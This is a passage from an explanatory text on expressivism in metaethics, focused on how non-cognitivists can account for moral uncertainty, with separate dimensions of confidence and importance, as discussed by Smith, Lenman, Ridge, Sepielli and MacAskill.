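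Gibbard combines his theory with psychology, speculating that natural selection gave humans elaborate social emotions, including guilt, resentment, shame and disdain, and that language then gave us a way to control them together. He also discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly jump to moral conclusions and then reason like lawyers to defend them. If this is right, most people start with many reactions to particular kinds of situation and use principles to discipline them. When I tell myself that you had as much right to the cake as I did, I bring one feeling under a general rule. Sidgwick attempted the harder task of bringing all such feelings under one rule, but he did not succeed.

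Consistency does not require anyone to go that far. A hyperplan could contain a separate verdict for each of billions of situations, with no pattern that a short program could reproduce. But an expressivist may decide that some of her reactions do not belong in her plan. Schroeder's example is the old and widespread belief that we owe less to people who are far away. Evolution in small groups may explain why people held this belief, but whether to keep it is a further question about how to live, and Schroeder points out that the explanation does not make the belief attractive.

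### Confidence and importance

Expressivism also allows morality to have something to maximise, but does not require it. R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements prescribe rather than describe, was a utilitarian. Clara's preferences between law and music are incomplete, so no utility function represents them, but she could still turn them into a plan and follow it in every situation.

Expressivists have more trouble explaining how someone can be unsure what to maximise. Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation*, points out that moral judgements vary in confidence, in importance, and in how well they withstand new information. I might be very confident that bodily pleasure has moderate value, and have only a little confidence that autonomy has great value. Desires can also be more or less stable under new information, but a desire has only one strength at a time, which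 cannot represent both confidence and importance.

Weighing moral theories by their probability requires both a person's confidence in each theory and how much is at stake according to it. The method that MacAskill and colleagues favour, at least where theories are comparable, multiplies these two numbers for each theory and adds up the results. Suppose Nina is 20% confident that eating meat is a serious wrong, with a badness of 100, and otherwise thinks it harmless. Omar is certain that it is a minor wrong, with a badness of 20. The expected badness is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for Nina and 1 × 20 = 20 for Omar, so both should refuse meat if the pleasure of eating it is worth 15. A single desire of strength 20 would represent either of them. But if a good argument doubles Nina's confidence, her expected badness rises to 40, whereas Omar is already certain. We therefore need to know confidence and badness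 separately to work out how each person should respond to the argument.

Expressivists have proposed several candidates for a second number. One proposal measures importance by the strength of a desire, and confidence by the strength of the desire to have that desire. Smith objects that this assignment is arbitrary, since one could just as well reverse it. MacAskill and colleagues add the case of a demon who will harm your family unless you desire to keep your promises. You would strongly want to have that desire, but the threat would not make you any more confident that promises matter.

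Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, appeals to an improved version of oneself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed. My confidence that I should stop smoking is my confidence that my improved self would want me to stop, and the importance of stopping is how strongly he would want it. The theory remains expressivist because calling that self improved expresses my desire to follow him. Ridge offers a similar account based on an ideal adviser, and stresses that people can disagree about who is ideal. He mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect that considered knowledge and reason dangerous. According to Richard Holton, they would have seen their fully informed selves as something like Satan.

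These accounts explain uncertainty about what the adviser would say, but not uncertainty about whether to trust him. A utilitarian who is sure that her adviser would favour the greatest happiness may still doubt that happiness is all that matters. Lenman partly answers this by asking whether the improved self would approve of her following his advice. But a brainwashed self could pass that test, as in Carlsmith's example. Ridge suggested in 2003 that there may be no clear common-sense notion of confidence in one's whole conception of the good. But people, including some who are not philosophers, do seem to doubt utilitarianism itself.

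According to MacAskill and colleagues, Ridge later made confidence depend partly on the strength of a person's desire to follow the adviser relative to her other desires. They object that falling in love would then make someone less confident in morality, just by strengthening her other desires. If confidence depended instead on the absolute strength of the desire, depression, which can weaken all desires, would destroy moral confidence.

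The most promising solution, in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli 2012), applies Schroeder's idea. It represents confidence by how strongly a person is *for* blaming, and importance by how severe the blame is. Someone can be strongly for mild blame of tax evasion, and weakly for severe blame of factory farming. Sepielli argues that any form of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem can solve Smith's problem too. Gibbard's model could also include the extra number, by giving different weights to different combinations of world and plan. But the weights have to correspond to something in a person's mind, and MacAskill and colleagues doubt that plans come in degrees.

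They also object that depression could make someone less strongly for blaming anybody, and that it is unclear how to compare being for something with believing something, although people can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. Schroeder has suggested that believing something is itself a way of being for something, roughly being for proceeding as if it were true. This would put moral and factual confidence on one scale, but it requires an expressivist account of all belief, which many expressivists would be reluctant to accept. Realists avoid this difficulty because they can treat moral confidence as ordinary confidence in a belief.

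*Attitudinal Ambivalence* instead reinterprets moral doubt as ambivalence between attitudes, and argues that we should respond to ambivalence differently from uncertainty. If so, Nina may be wrong to multiply her doubts by the stakes. This account of doubt fits someone torn between loyalty to a friend and honesty to a stranger better than someone who has no strong feelings about insects and wonders whether they have rights.
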